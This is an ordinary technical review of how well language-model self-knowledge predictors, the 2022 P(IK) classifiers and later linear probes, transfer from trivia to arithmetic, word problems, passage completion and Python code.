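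Recalibration also does not fix ranking errors. On arithmetic, it could not raise the trivia-only classifier's AUROC to the four-task classifier's 0.987, so it would probably close most but not all of the gap between their Brier scores (0.194 for trivia-only, 0.042 for four-task). Kadavath and colleagues did not publish a recalibrated result that would test this.

### GSM8K and the sampled solution

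A typical GSM8K problem asks how much change a shopper gets from $20 after buying three apples, five oranges and six peaches at different prices. The model writes out its reasoning and then a final number, but the marking program checks only the number. One of the worked examples in Kadavath and colleagues' prompt has "four peaches" where it should have six, but the calculation still uses six and reaches the right change, so it would be marked correct.

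P(IK) is therefore harder to predict here than on Mixed-Arithmetic. The classifier has to estimate, before the model has written any reasoning, how many of 30 sampled solutions would end in the right number. One wrong step can ruin a solution. If a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it will finish a four-step problem correctly only about 41 percent of the time ($0.8^4$), and an eight-step one about 17 percent. The classifier isn't told how many steps a problem takes or which step this particular model tends to get wrong.

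Whether a model "knows" an answer can also depend on how much it reasons first. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 14.2 percent of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8 percent with maximal reasoning. A P(IK) classifier fitted to one setting would be badly wrong about the other, even though the model and the questions are the same.

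Sun and colleagues avoid the problem of the unseen chain by judging each step where it occurs. They took GSM8K problems that need only addition, had Gemma write every step as an equation, and applied probes trained only on bare three-digit sums. The probes judged about 85 percent of the steps correctly, nearly as well as probes trained directly on such steps. So a detector trained on sums can transfer to word problems when it judges the same operation at the same point. The 2022 classifier, by contrast, was trained on trivia and had to judge a solution before it was written.

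### Few solvable problems and a movable threshold

Even the 52-billion-parameter model, the only one tested on GSM8K, solved so few of the problems that the team sometimes lowered the threshold for a "known" problem from 0.5 to 0.25. At the lower threshold, a problem counts as known if the model solves it in at least 8 of 30 samples.

The lower threshold gives more positive examples, but it doesn't make them less noisy. A problem the model would solve one time in five in the long run has about a 24 percent chance of getting 8 or more correct samples out of 30.

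The threshold for counting a problem as a success also affects how to read the shift from underconfidence in the trivia-only classifier to overconfidence in the four-task one. Kadavath and colleagues don't give the threshold in the caption of the chart that shows this shift. Suppose a classifier correctly gives 0.3 for a problem with 9 correct samples out of 30. With a threshold of 0.25, the problem counts as a success and the classifier looks underconfident. With a threshold of 0.5, it counts as a failure and the classifier looks overconfident. So if the chart uses 0.25, the four-task classifier's overconfidence is real, but some of the trivia-only classifier's underconfidence may come from the labels. If it uses 0.5, the underconfidence is real and some of the overconfidence may come from the labels.

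The extra training tasks raised the classifier's confidence scores on GSM8K and improved its ranking of problems, but they also shifted its errors from underconfidence to overconfidence. This is more dangerous for someone who wants a system to decline hopeless problems, because an overconfident classifier lets the model attempt problems it will get wrong, while an underconfident one makes it decline problems it could have solved.

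Models have since gone from solving few GSM8K problems to solving nearly all of them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that a model with 2.6 billion parameters, a twentieth of the size of Anthropic's largest in 2022, got 94.2 percent of its readable answers right on 600 GSM8K problems. Always predicting 1 would give a Brier score of 0.058 on those answers. An earlier run of the same experiment allowed only 224 tokens per solution, half as many as the later run, and only 60.6 percent of answers counted as correct. Many of the others were marked wrong because the limit cut the solution off. A classifier trained on such labels would partly learn which problems need long solutions.

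### Adding hints

Besides ranking GSM8K problems against each other, Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK) by keeping the problem the same and varying how much help came with it. After the problem they put the words "Here is a hint:" and a worked solution, which contains the answer when complete. In their printed example, four pupils collect points towards a school trip, and the hint goes through each pupil's total and ends with the number of points still missing.

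The researchers cut hints off at fixed fractions of their length to vary the amount of help, and used correct, wrong and irrelevant hints to vary its quality. The wrong hints were solutions with a wrong final answer, written by the 52-billion-parameter model. The irrelevant hints belonged to other problems.

The scores generally rose as the classifier received more of the hint. The rise was more consistent for the four-task classifier than for the trivia-only one, especially with partial hints. The team compared correct, wrong and irrelevant hints using only the four-task classifier. Correct hints led to higher scores than wrong ones, though wrong hints partly misled the classifier. Irrelevant hints lowered the score. Neither classifier was trained on questions with hints.

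This is better evidence than the GSM8K ranking that the scores respond to something relevant. The problem stays the same, so a fixed estimate of its difficulty cannot explain the changes. Text length cannot explain them either, since an irrelevant hint also makes the text longer but lowered the score. Only checking whether the hint mentions the same people and numbers as the problem would explain the lower scores for irrelevant hints, but not the gap between correct and wrong hints, because wrong hints mention the right people too. Some of that gap could still come from style if the correct hints were the dataset's own solutions, as the printed example appears to be, and the model wrote the wrong ones.

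The experiment doesn't include the model's accuracy with each kind of hint. P(IK) is supposed to match the chance of success, so a hint should raise it only if the hint raises accuracy by a similar amount. Later studies of other models provide some of this data. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that correct hints raise accuracy most where a model does badly without them. On GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, correct hints raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini from 68 to 87 percent. The 2022 model failed most GSM8K problems, so it probably had a lot to gain from a correct hint, and its higher P(IK) scores were reasonable. *Give me a hint* (2024) found that random and adversarial hints made models do worse, which fits the lower P(IK) scores for irrelevant hints.

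The classifier most likely erred on problems with wrong hints. In *Unspoken Hints*, wrong hints did little harm on advanced mathematics but misled models on mid-level mathematics and some logic tasks. The wrong hints used in 2022 were also mistakes the model had already made once, so it may have been especially likely to follow them. If it followed them, it was less likely to succeed with the hint than without it, and the classifier's score should have fallen below its score for the problem alone, as it did for irrelevant hints.

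## Reading: passage completion and questions with a supporting article

In LAMBADA, the passage-completion task, the prompt contains nearly everything the model needs, and general knowledge is little help. The classifier trained only on trivia did worse on it than on any other task. But P(IK) rose sharply when Kadavath and colleagues put a supporting Wikipedia article before a trivia question, as it should if the score reflects what the model has just read.

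### Guessing the last word of a scene

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues built the task in *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) by removing the final word from short passages of unpublished novels. In one passage, Julia tells a man with a cigarette that she has already focused on her friend and that he only has to click the shutter. In the last sentence, he throws the cigarette away and takes the ____. The missing word, "camera", is obvious from the whole passage but nearly impossible to guess from the last sentence alone.

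Paperno and colleagues kept a passage only if two people, one after the other, guessed the missing word from the full text. The passage was then shown without its earlier sentences to up to ten people, who had three guesses each, and was dropped if any of them got the word from the last sentence alone. About one candidate in 25 passed, which left 10,022 passages averaging about 75 words and punctuation marks.

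In more than 80 percent of the passages, the missing word appears earlier in the text. Names make up 48 percent of the missing words, and all of those names occur in the passage. The task is still hard. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage gives the right answer only 7.3 percent of the time, and the 2016 language models did far worse, at 0.1 percent at most.

LAMBADA tests passage completion rather than question answering about a text. A model does well if it keeps track of who is speaking, what people are holding and how the scene is likely to continue, which is part of comprehension. But a good score does not show that the model can find a detail in a long document or notice that a document leaves a question open. BoolQ and CosmosQA, two reading-comprehension sets used in later work on the open model Qwen-14B, come closer to testing these skills.

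Also, only the novelist's own word counts as correct, so a model that fully understands the scene but picks a synonym is marked wrong. A low P(IK) can therefore be correct even if the model understands the passage.

### The fill-in-the-blank prompt

Kadavath and colleagues presented each passage as a question. Each began with the instruction "Please complete the following passage by filling in the blank", then gave the passage with a blank, a full stop and a small arrow at the end, and finished with the word "Answer:". Solved examples came first. In one, a telephone operator places a call for a deaf woman named Gloria, and the solution is "gloria", without the passage's capital letter.

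The blank and the arrow resemble the format in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which also explains their purpose. Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must end the sentence, so a language model that simply continues the text also gives probability to words that would carry the sentence on. Solved examples with a blank make this requirement clear. GPT-3 got 76.2 percent right when it continued the passage, 72.5 percent with one solved example in the new format, and 86.4 percent with several. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic paper whose architecture and training setup the P(IK) models share, lists both formats and also uses the blank for tests with solved examples.

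### How bad a Brier score of 0.431 is

The trivia-only classifier gave uniformly low scores on LAMBADA. The Brier score puts a minimum on how far off they were. The decomposition, rearranged, is

$$\text{calibration term} = \text{Brier} + \text{resolution} - p(1-p)$$

Resolution cannot be negative, and $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25 for any base rate $p$, so the calibration term is at least $0.431 - 0.25 = 0.181$. This term is the average squared gap between the scores and the success rates, so the typical gap, its square root, is at least $\sqrt{0.181} \approx 0.43$, or more than 40 percentage points.

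Some made-up cases narrow down what the base rate could be. Suppose the classifier gave every passage the same score $s$. With a share $p$ of passages that the model can answer, the Brier score is

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = s^2 + p(1-2s)$$

Setting this equal to 0.431 gives the share that each score would require.

| Score given to every passage | Share the model can answer | Gap in percentage points | Brier score after perfect recalibration |
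|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 43 | 0.245 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 43 | 0.249 |
| 0.2 | 65% | 45 | 0.227 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 55 | 0.126 |

If the classifier gave every passage a score of 0.2, for example, the model would have to know about 65 percent of them, which is believable. GPT-3's 86.4 percent is for a larger model and a different way of choosing answers, but even the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, with solved examples, beat the previous record of 68 percent. GPT-3 did better on LAMBADA than on TriviaQA, where it reached 71.2 percent with several solved examples. If Anthropic's model had the same pattern, the classifier was least confident on a task that was easier for the model than the trivia used to train the classifier.

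Grading against yes-or-no labels may explain part of the gap in the table, but it cannot explain why a classifier would score nearly everything low.

Training on all four tasks, including LAMBADA, brought the Brier score down to 0.108 and raised AUROC from 0.606 to 0.853. The last column of the table helps separate the improvement that comes from correcting the overall level of the scores from the improvement that comes from telling passages apart. In the 65 percent case, replacing every 0.2 with 0.65 would lower the Brier score from 0.431 to 0.227 without distinguishing any two passages. To get from 0.227 to 0.108, the classifier has to learn which passages the model will get wrong. The real trivia-only scores varied a little and ranked the passages somewhat better than chance, so recalibrating them would do slightly better than 0.227, but probably not come anywhere near 0.108.

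### Unfamiliar format or a missing memory

The scores may be low because the classifier was trained only on trivia and this prompt was very different. Models are sensitive to the form of this task. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) tested T0, a model trained on a wide range of prompted tasks, with the fill-in-the-blank prompt. T0 got 27.8 percent right on the official text, which is all in lower case, and 40.5 percent on the version GPT-3's developers used, which keeps the original capitals and spacing.

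But that evidence concerns answering, and the classifier's problem was different. If the format had made the questions harder for the language model itself, its accuracy would have been low and the classifier's low scores would have been right. The format can explain the error only if it disrupted the classifier's scoring while leaving the model able to answer. That could happen, since fine-tuning on trivia adjusts the whole network to one kind of input. However, the arithmetic prompts were also new to the classifier, and its ranking there was excellent. LAMBADA passages also appear in the same frame as trivia questions, with the label "Question:", ten solved examples, and a score read at the end of the word "Answer:".

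The other explanation is that the classifier may have learned to detect whether the model remembers anything about the names in a question. This works on bare trivia questions, which the model answers correctly if it has stored the fact. But the model has no memory of the characters in an unpublished novel. This would explain why the classifier gave the passages low scores, however plainly the text pointed to the missing word, and why it also ranked them badly.

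This is a conjecture, though it fits the pattern better than an explanation based on format does. Unpublished text may still be in a model's training data, which complicates this explanation. GPT-3's developers found that a significant minority of LAMBADA appeared to be in their training data, though they thought it had a negligible effect on the results.

The success of four-task training doesn't show whether the format or a reliance on memory is to blame, because training on LAMBADA teaches the classifier both the format and that the passage is useful. Rewriting trivia questions as sentences with a blank and an arrow would separate the two explanations, but Kadavath and colleagues did not try this. Scores on trivia the model knows should collapse if the format is to blame and hold up if the classifier relies on memory.

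### A trivia question with its article

In the best-known example of a supporting article raising P(IK), the 52-billion-parameter model was asked "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" Its P(IK) was 18 percent for the question alone and 78 percent when the question followed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, which gives the founding date in its first sentence.

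The team repeated this with questions from TriviaQA, which come with relevant Wikipedia articles. They computed P(IK) for each question alone and again with its article as background material, cut to 7,000 tokens if it was longer. The average score rose, and it rose more for short articles than for long ones. Kadavath and colleagues presume this is because the answer is easier to extract from a short text. Another possible reason is that the cut removed the answer from some of the longest articles.

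They had trained P(IK) only on bare questions, so they took the result as a sign that how models store long-term memories is connected to how they use information in the prompt. The memory explanation for LAMBADA suggests that this connection is limited, because there too the answer was usually in the prompt, but the scores stayed low.

As with the hints, the experiment lacks the model's accuracy with the added text. A later experiment on an open model supplies such figures, though with another kind of predictor. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy. To compute it, they sampled ten answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the entropy of the groups:

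$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Ten answers that all mean the same give 0. A split of eight to two gives 0.50, and six equally common meanings give 1.79.

Adding TriviaQA's supporting text to the prompts of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, raised its accuracy from 26 to 78 percent and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. Although the probe was trained only on prompts without supporting text, its estimated probability of high entropy also shifted clearly downwards from a cluster around 0.9.

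This makes it more believable that P(IK) was responding to a real change in what the model could do, but it is not a replication. The probe predicts whether the model's answers will vary, not whether they will be right. In this test it also read the network's activations at the end of an answer, after the model had already used the text, whereas the 2022 classifier had to estimate the article's usefulness before the model wrote anything.

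Fu and colleagues again asked for the judgement before the answer. They had Qwen2.5-7B write a solution to a mathematics problem, then repeatedly asked it whether it could solve the problem, given more and more of that solution. Its replies moved towards a firm yes or a firm no. The AUROC they report measures how well the early scores predict the model's own final yes or no. It is therefore evidence that the judgement depends on context, but not that context makes the judgement more accurate.

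### Articles that don't help

Every article in the 2022 experiment was relevant. An operator who uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, also needs the score to be reliable when a document is useless. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, give five rules for how a model's uncertainty about its answer should change when a document is added, assuming the document is accurate.

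| The model's answer, once it has the document | What the document does | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Supports the answer | Fall |
| Stays the same | Contradicts the answer | Rise |
| Changes from wrong to right | Supports the new answer | Fall |
| Changes from right to wrong | Supports the old answer | Rise |
| Stays the same | Has nothing to do with the question | Stay about the same |

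None of the existing methods they tested obeyed all five rules, and these methods usually broke three. P(IK) was not among the methods, and it cannot follow the rules literally because it is not given an answer. But the last row still suggests that an unrelated article should leave P(IK) about where it was, or a little lower if the article distracts the model. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) fell when they added irrelevant hints to word problems, but they did not test irrelevant articles on trivia.

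That gap matters for the rodeo example because the article repeats "rodeo", "hall of fame" and "2013" from the question. A classifier could raise its score because these words match, without detecting that the article names a state. An article about another hall of fame that doesn't contain the answer would test this.

### Context that counted in one test and not in the other

One possible reason the classifier uses an article but ignores a passage is that a prompt with an article still ends with a question about a named thing, and the article makes an answer easy to retrieve. If the network represents "an answer is available" in much the same way whether the answer comes from memory or from the page, a trivia-trained classifier would pick it up. A LAMBADA passage has no such question, so the same signal may not arise until the model starts to produce the missing word. This explanation is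 a guess that no experiment on these models has tested.

Kadavath and colleagues don't say which of their classifiers they used for the articles. If they used the one trained on four tasks, it had already learned from LAMBADA that a text in the prompt can supply the answer, so there would be no contrast to explain.

The two tests also measure different things. The article test measures whether the average score rises when the text is added, so a classifier can pass it while being badly calibrated and ranking poorly. The LAMBADA test measures calibration and ranking, always with the text present. It is quite possible that the passages raised the trivia-only classifier's scores from very low to low. Showing the classifier each last sentence alone, then the whole passage, would show whether they did. The comparison would be unusually clean because Paperno and colleagues filtered for passages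 where people could guess the last word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone.

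## Python functions: weak transfer to code

The classifier trained only on trivia was much worse at ranking Python function problems than new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.687 against 0.864. A half-finished Python file gives the model some context, but the model has to write the missing function itself, whereas the missing word in LAMBADA usually appears somewhere in the passage.

### Eight thousand functions from GitHub

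Kadavath and colleagues collected Python repositories from GitHub that had at least one file with "test" in its name. They ran each repository's tests with a tool that records which lines the tests execute. They kept a function if passing tests executed at least half of its lines. This gave 8,000 functions, 6,000 for training and 2,000 for testing.

The same tests then checked the code that the model wrote after the docstring, the short description below a function's name. In the published example, the docstring specifies a random slice of an array with a given upper bound and at least one element.

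Grading code with tests can be too lenient or too strict. A program can pass despite errors in lines that the tests never run. Docstrings also seldom mention every convention, such as which error to raise on empty input, so a sensible program can fail for breaking a rule that wasn't in the prompt.

The team added the GitHub set because HumanEval is small, and AUROC estimates are noisier on small test sets. If a model could solve a fifth of the problems, an AUROC of 0.687 would have a standard error of about 0.016 on 2,000 problems and about 0.05 on 200. Their table of P(IK) results has no row for HumanEval, so their evidence about P(IK) on code comes from the GitHub functions.

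### The weak ranking and its repair

The trivia-trained classifier has an AUROC of 0.687 on Python functions, so in about 31 of 100 pairs it ranks an unsolvable function above a solvable one. Larger models did better. Training on all four tasks, including code, raised the AUROC to 0.881 and cut the errors to 12 in 100. The four-task classifier scored slightly lower on trivia, at 0.873, so Python problems are not inherently harder to predict.

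Even the 0.687 may owe little to self-knowledge. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 attempted 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A predictor given only each prompt's token count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.657, though it could learn little more than whether longer prompts were harder or easier. The comparison is loose, because the models and problems differ, and a GitHub file's length probably reveals less about a function than a problem statement's length does about the problem. Still, a predictor can get well above chance on code with very little information, and Kadavath and colleagues did not publish a length baseline.

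The classifier may also have improved with training on code because it learned which words tend to appear in hard functions. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested a predictor on LiveCodeBench that used only word frequencies. Its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 depending on the model, while their linear probes, trained on the same code problems, reached 0.91 at best. The 2022 team also doesn't say whether functions from one repository could end up in both the training and the test set. If they could, the classifier may have learned that the model does badly on a particular project.

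### Differences in format

The move from trivia to code changed much more than the subject.

| Task | Solved examples in the prompt | Prompt ends with | Model writes | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | "Answer:" | A few words | Text matches a reference answer |
| Mixed-Arithmetic | 10 | "Answer:" | A number | The right number |
| LAMBADA | 10 | "Answer:" | One word | The novelist's word |
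| GSM8K | 10, with reasoning | "Answer:" | Reasoning and a number | The right final number |
| Python functions | None | A docstring | The body of a function | Code passes the tests |

The third column may matter because the classifier's score comes from the last token of the prompt. In trivia training, that token was always the end of "Answer:", but on Python functions it was the end of a docstring, where the classifier had never been trained.

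The file also makes the task harder because it may define a helper function that implements most of the solution, or it may contain nothing useful, and the classifier has to distinguish these cases. Earlier functions in the file can partly make up for the missing solved examples, since they indicate what kind of code should follow.

Long functions also leave more room for error than trivia answers, just as long solutions to word problems do.

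"Knowing" means something different for trivia and code because they are graded differently. Trivia answers are graded by string comparison, which works best when a question has one expected answer, while code is graded by tests, which accept any program that behaves correctly. A classifier trained on trivia might have learned to give a high score when a single answer stands out, which would help less on code.

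The 2022 study can't separate the effects of these differences, but none of them makes prediction impossible, because the four-task classifier worked despite them all. The study also gives some reason to doubt that format alone determines how well a classifier transfers. The LAMBADA and GSM8K prompts look more like trivia prompts than the Python prompts do, but the trivia-only classifier's ranking was even worse on those tasks than on Python functions. Those tasks have difficulties of their own, though, so this comparison doesn't show how much the change of format hurt transfer to Python.

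Two tests that Kadavath and colleagues do not report would help separate the effect of subject from the effect of format. The first would use short questions about Python, such as which built-in function returns the length of a list, to keep the trivia format and change only the subject. The second would add ten solved functions and the word "Answer:" to the GitHub prompts, which would bring the format closer to trivia while the task remained programming.

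### Signals that need no training

The team also tested three signals that require no fine-tuning. All of them need at least one answer from the model.

The simplest is the model's loss on its own answer, a measure of how improbable the model found the words it produced. The team generated one answer at temperature 0, which means always taking the most probable next token, and averaged the loss over the $n$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of the answer to question $Q$:

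$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(a_i \mid Q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

They averaged the loss over each answer because harder programming problems tend to need longer answers, so a sum would partly measure length. On trivia, correct answers usually had a lower loss. On HumanEval, the loss was only somewhat informative about correctness, though the model did poorly on every problem with a high loss.

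The second signal is entropy, which averages the total loss over the 200 answers sampled for a question:

$$H(A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[-\sum_{i} \ln P(a_i \mid Q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\right]$$

Unlike the loss signal, entropy is summed over tokens, so longer answers tend to have higher entropy. On trivia, average entropy was lower for questions the model got right.

When a model writes varied programs for a problem, it may still know how to solve it, because many different programs can be correct. Suppose a model writes the same wrong program every time for one problem and picks evenly among eight correct programs for another. The entropy is 0 for the first problem and $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ for the second, so ranking problems by lowest entropy puts the one the model always fails above the one it always solves. Larger models wrote more varied correct programs, which is why the AUROC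 of entropy on HumanEval fell with model size.

The team's third signal also got worse on HumanEval as the models got larger. They put 30 of the model's answers to a question into one prompt and measured the average loss over the text. Repeated answers are easy to predict, so the loss is low when the model keeps giving the same answer.

Grouping answers by meaning, as Kossen and colleagues did to compute semantic entropy, might help. For code, one could run all the programs on the same inputs and group those that return the same outputs. The eight correct programs would then form one group with an entropy of 0. But a model that keeps making the same mistake would still look as if it knew the answer.

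The trends in loss and entropy also rest on a lenient definition of success on HumanEval. A problem counts as solved if there is a better than even chance that at least one of ten samples passes. If each sample passes independently with probability $q$, this requires

$$1 - (1-q)^{10} > 0.5$$

which holds when $q$ is above about 0.067. A model that solves a problem one time in 14 meets this standard, whereas P(IK) labels require more than half of the samples to be correct. The AUROCs of these signals on HumanEval are therefore not comparable with the P(IK) results on Python functions.

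The trivia-only classifier ranked Python functions better as model size increased, which suggests that it learned to do more than detect whether one answer dominates. If it had learned only that, its ranking should have become worse with size, as the ranking by entropy did on HumanEval. The argument would be stronger if both trends came from the same problems.

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) also found that most of the training-free confidence measures it tested were poorly calibrated on code completion, code repair and writing programs from a description. Some measures used the model's own probabilities, and others asked the model to reflect on its code. Platt scaling, which recalibrates scores with a sigmoid function, generally helped somewhat.

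### Code tests since 2022

No later study seems to have trained a predictor on trivia alone and tested it on code with an open model, although someone may have run such a test without publishing it as a paper. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained probes on 10,000 TriviaQA questions for two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, but its three out-of-domain test sets all consist of factual questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested their trivia-trained correctness direction on the math problems in GSM8K, but not on code.

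The closest study starts from mathematics. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained models to write down a confidence score before answering, much like the verbal version of P(IK) that the 2022 team abandoned. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. For each question, the model produces a group of $G$ responses. With $r_j = 1$ for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for a stated confidence $s$ is

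$$-\left(s - \hat{p}\right)^2, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is again the ground-truth P(IK), but it changes as the model trains. Li and colleagues argue that labels fixed in advance usually lead predictors to overfit to superficial patterns such as problem difficulty. They reward correct answers separately so that the model can't make its confidence scores look good by refusing to answer.

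One study trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics only, then tested them on mathematics, trivia and other factual questions, and two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. For comparison, it also trained a probe on the model's activations and a separate small model that predicted success from the question alone. These predictors could improve calibration on mathematics, but the gains did not consistently carry over to code or factual questions. This agrees with the 2022 result, where the classifier was trained on trivia instead of mathematics.

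Li and colleagues report that their own method transferred better. For the 3-billion-parameter model, expected calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.66 to 0.14. Some of that fall could come from lower confidence overall, which improves calibration for a small model that gets few hard factual questions right. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on code and tested it on the same benchmarks, with similar results. That experiment tested transfer from code to trivia, the reverse of the 2022 test.

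Transfer can fail even between coding tasks. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, notes that evidence on this kind of generalisation is limited. His probes could transfer between coding tasks and programming domains, but the loss of performance largely remained for real-world software projects. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) fitted a correctness direction on programs with inserted bugs. The direction worked on new programs with inserted bugs but did not transfer to plausible failed attempts at the benchmark's problems. These experiments concern code that already exists, so they do not test P(IK), but the change from one kind of faulty program to another is much smaller than the change from trivia to programming.

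## Trivia-trained linear probes on open models, 7 to 70 billion parameters

Anthropic never released the models from its 2022 experiment, so nobody outside the company can rerun it on them. The closest counterpart on open models is by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who also trained a predictor on TriviaQA and tested it on other kinds of question. Their predictor is a linear probe on a frozen model, so where it transfers, the information was probably already in the model.

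### A direction from two averages

The model gives one answer to each trivia question at temperature 0, and the team marks it right or wrong. They also record the activations $h$ at one layer after the model has read the question and before it writes anything. The correctness direction $w$ is the average activation for the $n_1$ questions the model got right minus the average for the $n_0$ it got wrong:

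$$w = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} h_i, \qquad \text{score}(h) = w \cdot h$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 2) for wrong ones. The direction $w$ is then the difference, (2, −1). A new question with activation (2, 0) scores 4, and one with (0, 2) scores −2, so the probe ranks the first question higher. The 4 is not a probability, and multiplying $w$ by ten would change the score to 40 without changing the ranking.

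To choose which layer the probe reads, the team set aside the first 10,000 TriviaQA questions, tried every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones, and kept the layer with the best AUROC. This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They then split the remaining trivia questions into five parts and tested each part with a direction computed from the other four. They used the same layer on all the other test sets.

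| Test set | Example question | Share the six models got right |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | In which US state do teams play baseball in the Cactus League? | 60–93% |
| Notable People | What year was Barack Obama born? | 43–98% |
| Cities | In which country is the city of Barcelona located? | 46–80% |
| Math operations | What is 531 times 955? | 74–82% |
| Medals | Which country won gold in men's individual sabre at the 1964 Olympics? | 30–84% |
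| GSM8K | A school-level word problem | 11–44% |

Every prompt has three solved examples and ends with "Answer:", so the format changes much less between tasks than it did between trivia and Python functions in 2022. The GSM8K examples give only a final number, which probably explains why these models did so badly on problems that a much smaller model solves easily when it writes out its reasoning.

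### The AUROC results

The six models come from three families: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral. DeepSeek trained one of the Qwen models further to imitate its reasoning model R1. The team compared the probe with two baselines that don't use the model's internal activations. One asks the model for a percentage, with the question "How confident are you that you can answer correctly", followed by the test question. The other is a classifier that uses only an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that an OpenAI model computes to summarise a text's meaning. It is trained on TriviaQA to predict which questions the tested model gets right.

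| AUROC | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Math ops. | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
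| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.670 | 0.578 |
| *Probe, average* | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| *Text classifier, average* | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| *Stated confidence, average* | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The probe ranked city questions and sums more accurately than the trivia it was trained on. As with Mixed-Arithmetic in 2022, this may only mean that those questions vary more in difficulty. Barcelona is easier to place than an obscure town, so even a rough measure of familiarity ranks many pairs of questions correctly.

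The text classifier in the table, a logistic regression on the embedding, did slightly better than the probe on trivia. A more flexible text classifier, built from many small decision trees, averaged 0.86 on trivia and beat the probe for all six models, but it averaged only 0.57 on birth years and 0.45 on sums. A classifier trained on question text alone can therefore do very well on new trivia by learning things that don't carry over to other kinds of questions. The probe did worse on trivia but lost much less elsewhere, which is the best evidence in the study that it reads something about the model's own state.

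The logistic text classifier did worse than chance on sums for five of the six models, with an AUROC of 0.337 for the DeepSeek model. The team attributes AUROCs slightly below 0.5 to noise, but 0.337 is too low for that. The classifier had evidently learned a pattern that goes with correct answers on trivia but wrong answers on sums.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues claim that the probe outperforms both baselines outside trivia except on GSM8K, and that it leads by 28 to 39 AUROC points (hundredths) on sums. Their own table contradicts both claims. The confidence that Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, stated about sums predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.913, well above the probe's 0.835. For the other five models, the probe led the better baseline by 16 to 35 points. On Olympic medals its lead was small, less than a point for Mistral 7B, and for Qwen 2.5 7B the text classifier beat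 it, 0.622 to 0.586. The probe still wins in most cases, so the general conclusion holds.

That model also had the best probe results on trivia and medals. The team suggests that larger models may predict their own correctness better, though they tested only one model of that size, and the 32-billion-parameter model had the second-lowest AUROC on trivia.

### The ranking transferred and the cutoff often did not

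A projection onto a direction is not a probability, so the study has no calibration curves or Brier scores to compare with those from 2022. Instead, the team turned the probe into a yes-or-no classifier, with a cutoff chosen on the training data, and reported its accuracy on each test set. They did this once with the direction and cutoff from trivia, and once with a direction and cutoff from the same kind of question as the test set.

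These accuracies seem to be balanced, meaning they average the classifier's accuracy on questions the model got right and its accuracy on questions the model got wrong. Llama 3.1 8B fails about 87 percent of GSM8K problems, so a classifier that always predicted failure would have an ordinary accuracy of about 0.87 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The trivia classifier scores exactly 0.500, as would any classifier that gives every question the same label.

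| | Cities: AUROC | Cities: accuracy, trivia cutoff | Cities: accuracy, own training | Sums: AUROC | Sums: accuracy, trivia cutoff | Sums: accuracy, own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.714 | 0.858 | 0.755 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.880 | 0.797 | 0.808 | 0.835 | 0.520 | 0.943 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.842 | 0.515 | 0.762 | 0.837 | 0.792 | 0.938 |
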